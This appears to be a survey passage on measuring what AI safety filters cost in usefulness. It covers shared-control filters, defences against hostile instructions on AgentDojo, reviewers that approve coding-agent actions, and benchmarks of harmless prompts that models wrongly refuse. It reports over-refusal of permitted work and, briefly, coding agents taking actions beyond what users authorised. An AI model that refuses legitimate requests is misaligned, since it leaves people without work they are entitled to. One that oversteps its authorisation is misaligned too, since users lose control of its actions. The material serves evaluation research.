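A filter that intervenes far more often than the one in the racing study does not necessarily make an assistant much less useful. In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, Uzun and Yildiz (2026) simulated an F-16 in which an automatic assistant's steering commands were added to those of a pilot modeled by equations. The filter restricted only the assistant, and it kept the aircraft's motion and the pilot's workload close to what they would have been if the pilot had flown alone.

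The task was to follow a changing target for the angle of the aircraft's nose. Uzun and Yildiz ran it with a working assistant and with four kinds of faulty one, and compared the tracking error with that of the pilot alone:

| Assistant | Change in error, no filter | Change in error, with filter | Time the filter was active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | −30.2% | −12.9% | 57.7% |
| Command drifts steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% | 100% |
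| Command frozen | +7.5% | −0.5% | 100% |
| Command reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% | 67.1% |
| Command 35 times too strong | +76.7% | −13.3% | 97.2% |

In the fault scenarios, the filter was active between 67% and 100% of the time. Most of this activity was useful, because a filter should keep overriding an assistant whose command is frozen. The filter reduced usefulness in the first row, where the assistant was working and the filter was active least. The assistant reduced the error by 30.2% without the filter but only by 12.9% with it, so the filter removed more than half of the benefit.

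Uzun and Yildiz intended part of this loss of accuracy. A pilot with too little to do may stop following what the aircraft is doing, so their filter limits how far the assistant can reduce the workload. However, the simulated pilot is a set of equations and cannot lose concentration, so the simulation measures the lost accuracy but not the attention the filter was supposed to preserve. A real pilot might also react to the filter continually cutting back the assistance.

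### ReGuard, a learned filter for language-model agents

Pandya and colleagues built ReGuard, a filter for language models that act as agents. They used trial and error in a simulator to train a small open model, with about a billion parameters, to estimate whether the agent could still avoid failure and to choose a recovery action when the agent's own choice looked unsafe. The filter does not depend on the agent's inner workings, so the same copy can protect several different agents.

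In the driving task, a language model steers a car past two obstacles using a written description of the scene. Every half-second it chooses left, right or straight ahead. The car moves at a constant 10 m/s and cannot brake, so the model can't keep the car safe by declining to act.

Pandya and colleagues first let each filter do all the driving, to test its recovery actions on their own. ReGuard reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A filter with access to exact positions, which served as an approximate upper limit, reached it in 85.2%. General-purpose models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5 did much worse when told to act as the filter, with success rates between 22% and 40%. Another small model, trained on a language model's labels of whether each single action was safe, succeeded in 44.4% of runs. Training it instead on labels from the filter with exact positions raised this to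 81.9%, so the language model's unreliable labels explain most of the gap.

They then checked how well each filter distinguished safe actions from unsafe ones. Because "positive" means safe in their paper, its false negative and true negative rates appear here as false positive and detection rates:

| Filter | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| ReGuard | 1% | 56% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 58% | 58% |
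| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 94% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3% | 5% |

GPT-5 flagged nearly every action and Llama flagged almost none. Neither could tell safe actions from unsafe ones, but Llama would look almost as good as ReGuard if judged by its false positive rate alone. The false positive rate and the detection rate also use slightly different tests of safety. The false positive rate counts an action as safe if the best available recovery could still have saved the car, whereas the detection rate depends on what happened when the filter attempted its own recovery.

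ReGuard's errors were mostly too permissive. It missed 44% of unsafe actions, which Pandya and colleagues attribute to overestimating its ability to recover. Such a filter rarely interferes, partly because it lets through actions it should have stopped.

In the next experiment, ReGuard intervened only when it classified an agent's action as unsafe. Pandya and colleagues compared it mainly with LlamaGuard, a safety classifier for language models, which they had retrained to predict whether the next move would cause a crash. The retrained LlamaGuard had no recovery action, so it stopped the run when it detected danger. Across three agents of different sizes, it had the lowest failure rate, but its success rate was no higher than that of the agents with no filter. ReGuard had the highest success rate.

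If an agent reaches the goal in 45 of 100 runs and crashes in the other 55, a perfect stop-only filter would halt those 55 runs just before the crash. The failure rate would fall to zero, but the success rate would stay at 45%, because a stopped car does not reach its destination. A filter with false positives would also halt some of the 45 good runs. The simulator also let the filter end a run instantly, which no filter could do with a real car at 10 m/s.

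Pandya and colleagues found that adding a recovery action to the stop-only filter hardly helped, even when they used the action that had succeeded in 81.9% of runs when it did all the driving. The classifier looked only one move ahead, so it often detected the danger too late for any manoeuvre to avoid the obstacle.

Pandya and colleagues also warn against counting every intervention as a loss of usefulness, since a strong filter has to correct a weak agent often. For example, in their third task, ReGuard could only give advice, which it sent as sentences to another language model acting as the driver. Without ReGuard, the driver reached the goal in 44.9% of runs and failed in 54.7%. When ReGuard flagged moves it classified as unsafe, success rose to 64.2% and failure fell to 25.4%, with ReGuard intervening at 62.1% of steps. Failures fell by 29 points but successes rose by only 19, because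 about 10% of runs ended in neither. For a version of the driver that did the opposite of any advice that did not sound urgent, success rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, with ReGuard intervening at 72.4% of steps.

The researchers gave ReGuard the correct manoeuvre, so this task tested only how persuasively it could word its advice. People may also respond to warnings quite differently from a language model told to be stubborn.

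The shopping task gives the least information about usefulness because a run counted as a success if the final total was below $50, whatever remained in the cart. A filter that removed the one item the customer needed would have scored as well as one that removed a duplicate. ReGuard and GPT-4o each brought seven of eight over-budget carts under the limit, while three smaller models without this training did so for four or five.

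### Software agents on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, is a standard test for this kind of comparison in software agents. It was designed to test defences against hostile instructions in the material an agent reads, using simulated tasks in banking, office work, travel and the messaging service Slack. *Render Before Reading* (2026) explains that the benchmark checks the user's task separately from the attacker's goal. Researchers can therefore remove the hostile material and count how many ordinary tasks the agent completes with a defence on and off.

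The newest results vary widely. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) used published logs to recalculate scores for several defences on the same 76 tasks. *NOMOS* (2026) tested a gate that checks each of the agent's actions against written rules, running each task three times for a total of 48 runs per defence. *CT0* (2026) compared two learned guards, S1 and S2, on 32 tasks.

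| Tasks | Defence | Completed without it | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 tasks | Classifier for hostile text | 67.1% | 42.1% |
| 76 tasks | Tool filter | 67.1% | 69.7% |
| 76 tasks | Repeating the user's request | 67.1% | 82.9% |
| 48 runs | Rule-based gate | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| 48 runs | Tool filter | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| 32 tasks | S1 guard | 23 of 32 | 13 of 32 |
| 32 tasks | S2 guard | 23 of 32 | 22 of 32 |

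The tool filter has a model read the task in advance and choose which tools the agent may use. If the model leaves out a tool that the task turns out to need, the agent cannot finish. This happened often enough in the NOMOS runs to reduce usefulness by 20.8 percentage points, but the same kind of filter caused no measurable loss on the 76 tasks. A loss measured on one set of tasks with one agent may therefore be a poor guide to the loss with other tasks or agents.

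A larger loss of usefulness did not always bring more safety. The S1 guard reduced successful attacks from 16 in 64 runs to 4, but the agent completed ten fewer harmless tasks. The S2 guard reduced successful attacks to 2, and the agent completed only one fewer harmless task. A third guard used fixed text-matching rules and let no attack succeed. However, when hostile text was present, the agent completed only 18 of 64 user tasks with this guard, compared with 42 unguarded. As with the stop-only driving filter, the perfect safety score did not reflect how little work got done.

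Repeating the user's request reminds the agent of its task. This defence improved completion by nearly 16 points in the test, but it stopped far fewer attacks than the classifier or the tool filter.

Small differences in these tables need caution. The 8.3 points lost with the NOMOS gate amount to four runs out of 48. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that renaming a harmless tool with threatening words lowered completion by about 5 points on tasks that needed it, although the agent used the tool in 99.6% of runs. The uncertainty range for that drop was from less than 1 point to 10, and the paper calls the effect suggestive. Repeated tasks can also make a test look larger than it is. In the set-up described in *Render Before Reading*, the attack-free test may run the same user task many times, once for each attack it was originally paired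 with.

To save effort, some researchers replay old logs through a new filter. They count a task as completed only if the unfiltered agent finished it and the filter would have blocked none of its actions. The allowlist proposed in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* scored 60.1% by this method. The paper notes that this understates usefulness, because a live agent might find another way after a block. Replay also can't show a gain from filtering, because any task the unfiltered agent failed still counts as failed.

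AgentDojo's tasks are also fairly static, so *StepGuard* (2026) tests its guard on a second benchmark, AgentDyn. AgentDyn has longer tasks that require replanning, and some of the outside instructions the agent encounters are helpful. A filter that treats every outside instruction as hostile would do worse on such tasks.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

Companies have published per-action error rates for commercial coding agents, such as Claude Code's false positive rate of 0.4% on everyday work. Claude Code's classifier is conservative by design and treats anything the agent decides for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, does not authorise deleting a batch of them. Anthropic also tried a version that received the agent's commands but not the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but without those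 messages it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a similar reviewer for OpenAI's Codex. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a second agent reviews any action that would reach outside it. In a test on requests that users had already approved, the reviewer denied about 0.9%.

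The 0.9% is a false positive rate only if the users were right to approve those actions. People approve most permission requests almost automatically, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of them. So some of the 0.9% may have been risky actions that the reviewer caught and the users missed.

The denial rate also depends on which actions are counted. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. That is about 1% of the reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720.

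Harder cases produce much higher error rates. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of 128 scenarios that varied how risky an action was and how much it would affect. Claude Code's classifier blocked 22 of 111 acceptable actions, or 19.8%, and missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Many actions, such as edits inside the project, never reach the classifier, and the 22 blocks were 31.9% of the acceptable actions that did. The gap between 0.4% and 19.8% is probably because most everyday commands are easy to judge, while the test concentrated on ambiguous ones.

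None of these rates measures how many tasks an agent would have finished without the check. A wrongly blocked action may lead to one retry, or it may end a job meant to run overnight. Only running the same whole tasks with and without the check would distinguish these outcomes.

Anthropic has compared its classifier with human approval, the other realistic baseline. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers also became less attentive, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. However, the study inserted only dangerous commands, so it measured detection but not whether the classifier or the testers would block harmless commands more often.

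## Benchmarks of harmless requests that look harmful

Outsiders can't switch off a commercial chatbot's filters, so most researchers measure its caution by collecting harmless requests that sound dangerous and counting how many it refuses. One such request is how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). The resulting false positive rate applies only to the requests in that collection.

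### XSTest and its contrasting questions

In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with a second, dangerous meaning, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Others ask about a crime in a video game, or ask for a definition, a historical fact or a fictional character's private details.

A model that answered everything would get a perfect score on these questions. The researchers therefore also wrote 200 unsafe ones by changing as few words as possible, so that a question about killing a process becomes one about killing a person. In late 2023 they tested three models, two of them both with and without standing instructions to be safe:

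| Model | Safe questions refused, fully or partly | Unsafe questions refused, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with safety instructions | 59.6% | 100% |
| Llama 2 without them | 29.6% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B with safety instructions | 18.8% | 96.5% |
| Mistral 7B without them | 1.6% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 99.5% |

With its safety instructions, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that put a dangerous phrase in a safe setting such as a game. Röttger and colleagues attribute such failures to "lexical overfitting", meaning that a model reacts to a word like "kill" regardless of the rest of the sentence. GPT-4 refused a much narrower range of questions, and 13 of its 16 full refusals concerned the private details of fictional characters.

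The researchers caution that a good score doesn't show that a model handles harmless requests well in general, although a bad one does reveal a specific weakness. Their questions are all short, in English and without any earlier conversation.

### Generating the prompts automatically

Hand-written sets are small, and a random sample of ordinary requests contains very few that a model will refuse. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) generated harmless requests that look harmful automatically. They had Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, then rewrite each one as five harmless requests that were still likely to provoke a refusal. Three other models voted on whether each result was safe. If they voted a prompt unsafe, a model without safety training answered it, and the prompt stayed in the set if the answer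 was harmless.

OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, contains 80,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, along with about 600 harmful ones for contrast. It includes a hard subset of about 1,000 harmless prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. Among the 32 models tested, those that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Releases of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo show the same pattern. The refusal rate on the hard subset fell from 57.4% in an early 2023 release to 12.7% in a 2024 release, but the later release refused only 62% of the harmful prompts.

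A correlation between models could have many causes, but *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found the same link within single models. As three models were trained to refuse harmful prompts, their refusal rate on harmless lookalikes also rose, to more than 20%.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, made the prompts harder by using two language models. One wrote a request meant to look dangerous, the other judged whether it really was, and the first revised it in response. The researchers kept a request only if at least one of a pool of models refused it and a final check found it harmless. The dataset has about 16,000 prompts in 44 categories. Human annotators checked 1,100 of them for use as a test set, and the remaining 15,000 come with model answers for training.

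The same models refused 40.5% of FalseReject's prompts, 12.1% of XSTest's and 6.2% of OR-Bench's. In a wider test of 29 models in 2025, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully answered fewer than half of the test prompts, while DeepSeek-R1 answered 87.5%. Larger models did not consistently answer more. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered 78.4%, and one with 405 billion answered 56.3%.

A fixed set of prompts gets easier as developers train new models, and different words trigger refusals in different models. Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* by building OVERBENCH, which adapts its prompts to each model. They trained a small classifier to predict which prompts a particular model would refuse, then calculated which words contributed most to that prediction, giving less weight to common words. They had GPT-4o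 mini write new harmless prompts around those words. If the classifier predicted that the model would refuse a new prompt, they used it as a starting point for generating more.

Repeating this for 25 models produced 450,000 prompts. Google's Gemma models refused the most, and two Llama models with 70 billion parameters refused the least. Models from the same family had similar refusal rates and often shared trigger words. For example, the word "sneak" frequently triggered refusals in both the Gemma and the Qwen models. A model released later would be tested on prompts written to target other models' weaknesses, so it might look less cautious than it is until someone repeats the process for it.

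Image generators also refuse harmless requests. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, generated 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories and found widespread over-refusal in several leading generators. They then had a model turn 1,800 of these prompts into harmful ones, reversing OR-Bench's method of turning harmful prompts into harmless ones. They also tried rewording prompts to avoid refusals, but this often changed what the prompt asked for. A user would then get a different image from the one requested, a loss that the refusal rate would not measure.

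People disagree about what is harmful, so Cheng and colleagues designed the process to let users generate a new set from their own policy.

| Benchmark | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts for contrast | Source of the harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 200 | Researchers wrote them by hand |
| OR-Bench | 80,000 | about 600 | A model rewrote harmful requests |
| FalseReject | about 16,000 | none of its own | Two models competed |
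| OVERBENCH | 450,000 | none | A model wrote around trigger words |
| OVERT | 4,600 | 1,785 | An automatic process for image prompts |

### How a reply becomes a score

The cheapest way to score a reply is to search it, usually at the start, for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Cui and colleagues scored the replies to all 80,000 prompts this way. On samples, the method's refusal rates differed from a GPT-4 judge's by 2.4 percentage points for one model and 1.2 for another.

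Keyword matching can overcount or undercount refusals. Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-4 how to dispose of a dead hamster, and the method counted the reply as a refusal because it began with condolences. The errors can be large with newer models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that matching the opening words gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while language-model judges put it at 20.9%, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. Claude Opus 5 declines in a more conversational way, so keyword matching gave it a rate of 7.0%, while the judges found 11.5%. The gap between the two models was therefore 26 percentage points by keyword matching and 9 by the judges' ratings.

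A judge is a language model that reads the reply and applies written definitions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares judges and keyword matching with three researchers' labels for replies to XSTest. Where the researchers agreed, a judge called WildGuard matched their labels on 96.3% of replies, and keyword matching did so on 90.0%. When replies they disagreed on were included, WildGuard matched the majority label on 89.5%. The difficult replies asked for clarification, or stated a limitation and then offered some help.

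The judge may also refuse to give a verdict. GPT-4 declined to classify 11 of the Mistral model's replies to unsafe questions because they were so harmful, and Röttger and colleagues counted those as full compliance. *JudgeSense* (2026) recommends reporting a judge's refusals separately, since rewording the instructions can change whether it gives a verdict.

Many researchers now label each reply as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. Partial refusals are the hardest to label consistently. When Röttger and colleagues labelled Llama 2's replies by hand, they classed 21.6% as partial refusals, but GPT-4 classed only 5.6% that way using the same definitions.

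Studies also define refusal differently. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a complete answer with an added moral disclaimer as compliance. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) counts it as a partial refusal, and *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) includes it in its refusal rate. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) tries to settle such cases by telling the judge to consider whether the reply delivers the requested output and to ignore its general helpfulness.

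### One set of replies, several scores

Zhang and colleagues publish a score, the useful safety rate, that gives credit for partial compliance:

$$\text{USR}_{\text{benign}} = \frac{\text{full compliance} + \text{safe partial compliance}}{\text{all harmless prompts}}$$

$$\text{USR}_{\text{toxic}} = \frac{\text{refusals} + \text{safe partial compliance}}{\text{all harmful prompts}}$$

To see how much the scoring rule matters, suppose a model replies to 20 harmless questions. The columns on the right show how many replies count as refusals under each rule.

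| Type of reply | Replies | Keywords | Judge: refusals only | Judge: partial answers too | Judge: moral disclaimers too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full answer that opens with "I'm sorry to hear that" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full answer with a moral disclaimer | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Partial answer | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Refusal in conversational words | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
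| Refusal that opens with "I cannot" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Refusal rate** | | **15%** | **15%** | **30%** | **40%** |

The refusal rate for the same replies ranges from 15% to 40%, depending on the scoring method. Keyword matching and the most lenient judge both give 15%, but only one reply counts as a refusal under both. Full answers make up 14 of the 20 replies (70%), and the useful safety rate on these harmless prompts is 17 out of 20 (85%).

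The difference between the last two figures is the share of partial answers, which varies a lot between models. In the FalseReject tests, it was 30 to 40 points for Microsoft's Phi-4 models and under 15 for GPT-4o, which mostly either answered in full or refused.

The useful safety rate counts a safe partial answer as a success for both harmless and harmful prompts. A model that gave only safe partial answers would score 100% on both measures, even though no legitimate user would get a complete answer.

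Training on a benchmark's own material can also inflate this score. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on general instructions, and added FalseReject's training examples for one of them. Those examples teach a model to separate the safe readings of a question from the unsafe ones and to answer the safe ones. On FalseReject's own test, the copy trained with them had a useful safety rate of 98.8%, compared with 57.4% for the other copy. On OR-Bench's hard subset, which other researchers had built, the rates were 64.7% and 44.6%. A developer who looked only at the first result would have thought the problem was almost solved.

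### Effects of wording, persona and the group mentioned

A single average can also hide large differences between versions of the same request. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 16 open models on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how polite a text is and rating how offensive it is. They worded the instructions in nine ways and used 15 personas, such as "a Muslim person" or "a physically-disabled person". Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they drew ten random pairings of persona and wording for each text.

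With a persona in the prompt, the models on average refused 1.4% of the sentence-logic questions, 5.6% of the politeness ratings and 14.7% of the offensiveness ratings. Refusal rates differed much more between models than between tasks. On the offensiveness task, one Llama 2 model refused 87.4% of the time and one Qwen2.5 model never refused. In a statistical analysis, the choice of model had the strongest influence on refusals, followed by the task, the persona and the wording.

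Adding a persona could still make a large difference. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model refused no requests for offensiveness ratings without a persona but 17.3% with one. Averaged over models and tasks, refusals were most common for the Black (14.7%) and White (12.3%) personas and least common for the male (4.3%) and able-bodied (4.2%) ones. Wording had the weakest overall effect, but the form of the answer strongly affected some models. Llama 3 8B refused 54.6% of requests for offensiveness ratings when it could answer freely, compared with 23.5% across all wordings.

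These figures do not show that Black users get more refusals. In at least the sentence-logic task, the researchers asked the model how a person from the group would classify the text, so a refusal may mean only that the model would not speak for the group. The researchers also scored replies by keyword, and their list of refusal openings included "no,". Some prompts were yes-or-no questions of the form "Would a Black person classify …?", so some counted refusals may have been answers.

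Im and colleagues found in a study of hate speech that the group a text mentions also affects refusals. They asked nine models to make hateful posts inoffensive while keeping their meaning, which is a legitimate task for a moderator. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%, and the choice of posts mattered as much as the choice of model. Mixtral, for example, refused 3.7% of one dataset and 32.5% of another that named social groups more often.

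To find out which groups were affected most, Im and colleagues calculated a bias ratio for each category $c$:

$$R_c = \frac{\text{share of refused posts that mention } c}{\text{share of all posts that mention } c}$$

A ratio of 1 means that a category makes up the same share of refused posts as of all posts. Nationality had the highest ratio, at 1.63, so if a tenth of all posts mentioned a nationality, about 16% of the refused ones would. Religion followed at 1.49 and political ideology at 1.36. Gender and sex had the lowest, at 0.81. The ratio doesn't account for how toxic the posts were, though. Refused posts were generally more toxic than average, and posts about nationality may have been more toxic than the others.

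Refusal rates also differed by language. Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of Spanish posts, while GPT-4o mini refused only 0.44% of Chinese ones. The posts came from different datasets, so language alone may not explain the gap. In a better test, the researchers translated English posts into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini rewrite them, and translated the results back. Its refusal rate on those same posts fell from 11.8% to 1.1%. The researchers suspect that models recognise harmful Chinese text less reliably. If so, some of this drop comes from a weakness in the safety training.

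All of these rates include answers with moral advice. The judge, a Phi-4 model, matched one human annotator on 83.5% of a sample, while two humans agreed with each other on 94.5%. Small differences between groups are therefore unreliable.

### Whether older sets still separate current models

XSTest was already becoming too easy in 2024, when Cui and colleagues noted that Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of its safe questions. By September 2026, the older sets were "close to saturated" for six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. A benchmark is saturated when most models score so well that it no longer separates them. For example, if one model refuses 2 of XSTest's 250 safe questions (0.8%) and another refuses 5 (2%), the difference is only three questions and could easily be chance.

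Saturation is a problem for benchmarks in general. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that a benchmark's age and the size of its test set had the most consistent effects on saturation. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, dropped the over-refusal part of WildGuard because it was saturated, but kept those of XSTest and OR-Bench.

Published prompts can also end up in training data. Lu and colleagues trained their models on all 250 of XSTest's safe prompts and also list XSTest among their tests, so their XSTest result is weak evidence of how the models would handle new questions.

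Older benchmarks such as XSTest are still informative for small models. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B that differed only in how their example refusals were written. The version trained on a stock refusal followed by a reason answered 39% of XSTest's safe questions. A second version, trained on the reason alone, answered 71%, and a third, trained on reasons that named the specific action requested, answered 80%. All three complied with at most 6% of the harmful requests in the main tests.

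OR-Bench's hard subset also still triggers refusals in some large models. In the original tests, Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of the prompts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 43.8%. In 2026, the refusal rate for Claude Opus 5 was 23.6%, although the judges were different. Refusals written by the model made up 6.2 points of that, and blocks by a separate classifier made up the other 17.4. A benchmark that reports only the combined rate would attribute the classifier's blocks to the model.

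*SSP-Bench* (2026), which generates new prompts for each test, found that Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models refused 98–99% of harmful prompts but answered only 78–84% of harmless ones. Across the models tested, questions about hate and discrimination drew the most false refusals, 16.3% on average, compared with 3.3% for questions about illegal activities. Scores on SSP-Bench had a weak negative correlation (−0.16) with scores on XSTest, so a model's rank on XSTest barely predicted its rank on SSP-Bench.

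Current filters may also react to things that older benchmarks hardly test. *GlobeBench* (2026) measures how well models can simulate environments in text, not refusals, but Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41.4% of its items and Claude Fable 5.1 refused 40.9%, almost always citing restrictions on cybersecurity. Their predecessors, Opus 5 and Fable 5, refused 64.0% and 80.2%. A model can therefore do well on questions about killing a process and still be unusable for a large part of someone's legitimate work.

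### What the scores leave out

None of these benchmarks measures how often people send such requests, which only production records can show. Their builders look for prompts that models refuse, so a high refusal rate is partly a result of the selection. If a model refuses 40% of prompts like FalseReject's, those refusals add 0.04 percentage points to the false positive rate on real traffic when one legitimate request in a thousand is of this kind, and 2 points when one in twenty is.

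The way prompts are selected can also make comparisons between models unfair. Some models' refusals were used to choose the prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset, so those models necessarily refused many of them. Cui and colleagues recommend the full set as a better guide to normal use. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set and 99.8% of the hard subset.

The scores also give every refusal the same weight. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that few people will ask for a fictional character's private details, whereas programmers often need to stop a process. A benchmark doesn't record whether the person could rephrase the question, find the answer elsewhere or get a usable reply from a weaker model. In the invented set of 20 replies, if a refusal loses all the value of an answer and a partial answer loses half, the total loss is the value of 4.5 full answers, or 22.5%. If a partial answer loses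 only a tenth, the total loss is 16.5%. Choosing between these figures would require evidence from the people who asked.

Finally, some of the "harmless" labels are debatable or wrong. *CourtGuard* (2026) cites as an example XSTest's privacy questions, where it can be unclear whether a detail is public or private. FalseReject's annotators kept questions that a model could answer safely given enough context, but a model that sees only the question may reasonably ask for that context first.

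Cui and colleagues estimated the rate of wrong labels in OR-Bench. Their three-model vote accepted 96% of harmless prompts and 16% of harmful ones. If 100 of every 1,000 generated prompts were harmful, the share of harmful prompts in the finished set would be:

$$\frac{100 \times 0.16}{900 \times 0.96 + 100 \times 0.16} = 1.8\%$$

That is a small error across 80,000 prompts, but the error rate could be much higher in the hard subset, because models are more likely to refuse a prompt that really is harmful. If harmful prompts were ten times as likely as harmless ones to be refused by three models, they would make up about 15% of the hard subset. A perfect filter would then refuse about 15% of the subset, and a model that refused nothing would answer about 150 harmful requests.

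## Tests in biology, chemistry, medicine and cybersecurity

A safety filter can often block specialists even if it rarely blocks ordinary users. General benchmarks contain few of the questions that a working chemist or security engineer would ask, so researchers have built separate tests for these fields.

### Chemistry questions at two levels

In 2025, Anthropic trained a system of classifiers to block information about chemical weapons, which Cunningham and colleagues later improved on. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the older system wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test.

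The same classifiers blocked only an additional 0.38% of general traffic. The researchers also selected 1,000 chemistry conversations from a public collection of chats. The assistant itself refused 3.6% of these, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the share they added for general traffic.

An average this low is compatible with heavy losses for a small group. Suppose 1% of legitimate requests come from research chemists, and a filter stops 26% of theirs and 0.12% of everyone else's:

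$$0.01 \times 26\% + 0.99 \times 0.12\% \approx 0.38\%$$

The chemists lose one request in four, while other users lose about one in 800.

Anthropic has since replaced both the classifiers and the model they protected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these results are now historical. Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of the exam questions at the same level of resistance to attack. They concluded that the small classifier had mostly failed to understand advanced chemistry, a problem that a more capable classifier could correct.

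### Matched prompts in protein design

In biology, *RefusalBench* (2026) compares 19 models, tested in May 2026, on requests about protein design. An unrelated benchmark of the same name, by Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), tests whether models decline to answer from flawed documents.

The biology benchmark has 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. The prompts in a group set the same task and differ only in the protein, so if a model refuses just one of them, the type of task cannot be the reason. The benign version names a harmless target, such as an ordinary human protein. The dual-use version names a protein that appears on a list of controlled pathogens and toxins, or that comes from an organism requiring a high-containment laboratory. The borderline version falls between them.

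Another 15 prompts test whether a model refuses when it clearly should. Each asks for practical help making something more harmful and mentions no vaccine, diagnostic test or other protective purpose. Every model received each prompt five times.

On the main 141 prompts, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. Three models refused more than half of the benign prompts, three refused about a third, and the other 13 refused 6% or fewer.

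Refusal rates also varied with the type of work. For benign targets, the four Anthropic models together refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure, 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme and every request to make a protein more stable. A structural biologist could therefore use these models with few interruptions, but an enzyme engineer would find them of little use.

### Youden's J

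A high refusal rate could mean that a model recognises danger well or that it refuses almost everything. Youden's J, a measure from medical diagnosis, separates these cases by subtracting the false positive rate $f$ from the detection rate $d$:

$$J = d - f$$

A perfect filter scores 1. A filter that stops harmful and harmless requests equally often scores 0, and one that stops harmless requests more often has a negative score. Two invented models, tested on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, show the difference from a refusal rate:

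| | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Refusal rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 90% | 92.5% | 0.05 |
| Model B | 80% | 5% | 42.5% | 0.75 |

Model A refuses more than twice as often, but it hardly distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. J also has a weakness, because it weights a percentage point of detection the same as a percentage point of false positives. A model that refused every harmful prompt and 25% of the harmless ones would also score 0.75, but would refuse five times as many legitimate requests as Model B.

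RefusalBench's abstract reports a J of 0.787 for Grok 4.20, while its public leaderboard reports 0.97. Both scores come from the same test results and use the refusal rate on benign prompts as the false positive rate. They differ because the abstract counts refusals of the dual-use prompts as detections, while the leaderboard counts refusals of the 15 prompts that every model should refuse. The table gives both scores.

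| Model | Refusal rate, main set | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Should-refuse prompts refused | J, dual-use | J, should-refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
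| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% | 0.379 | 0.064 |
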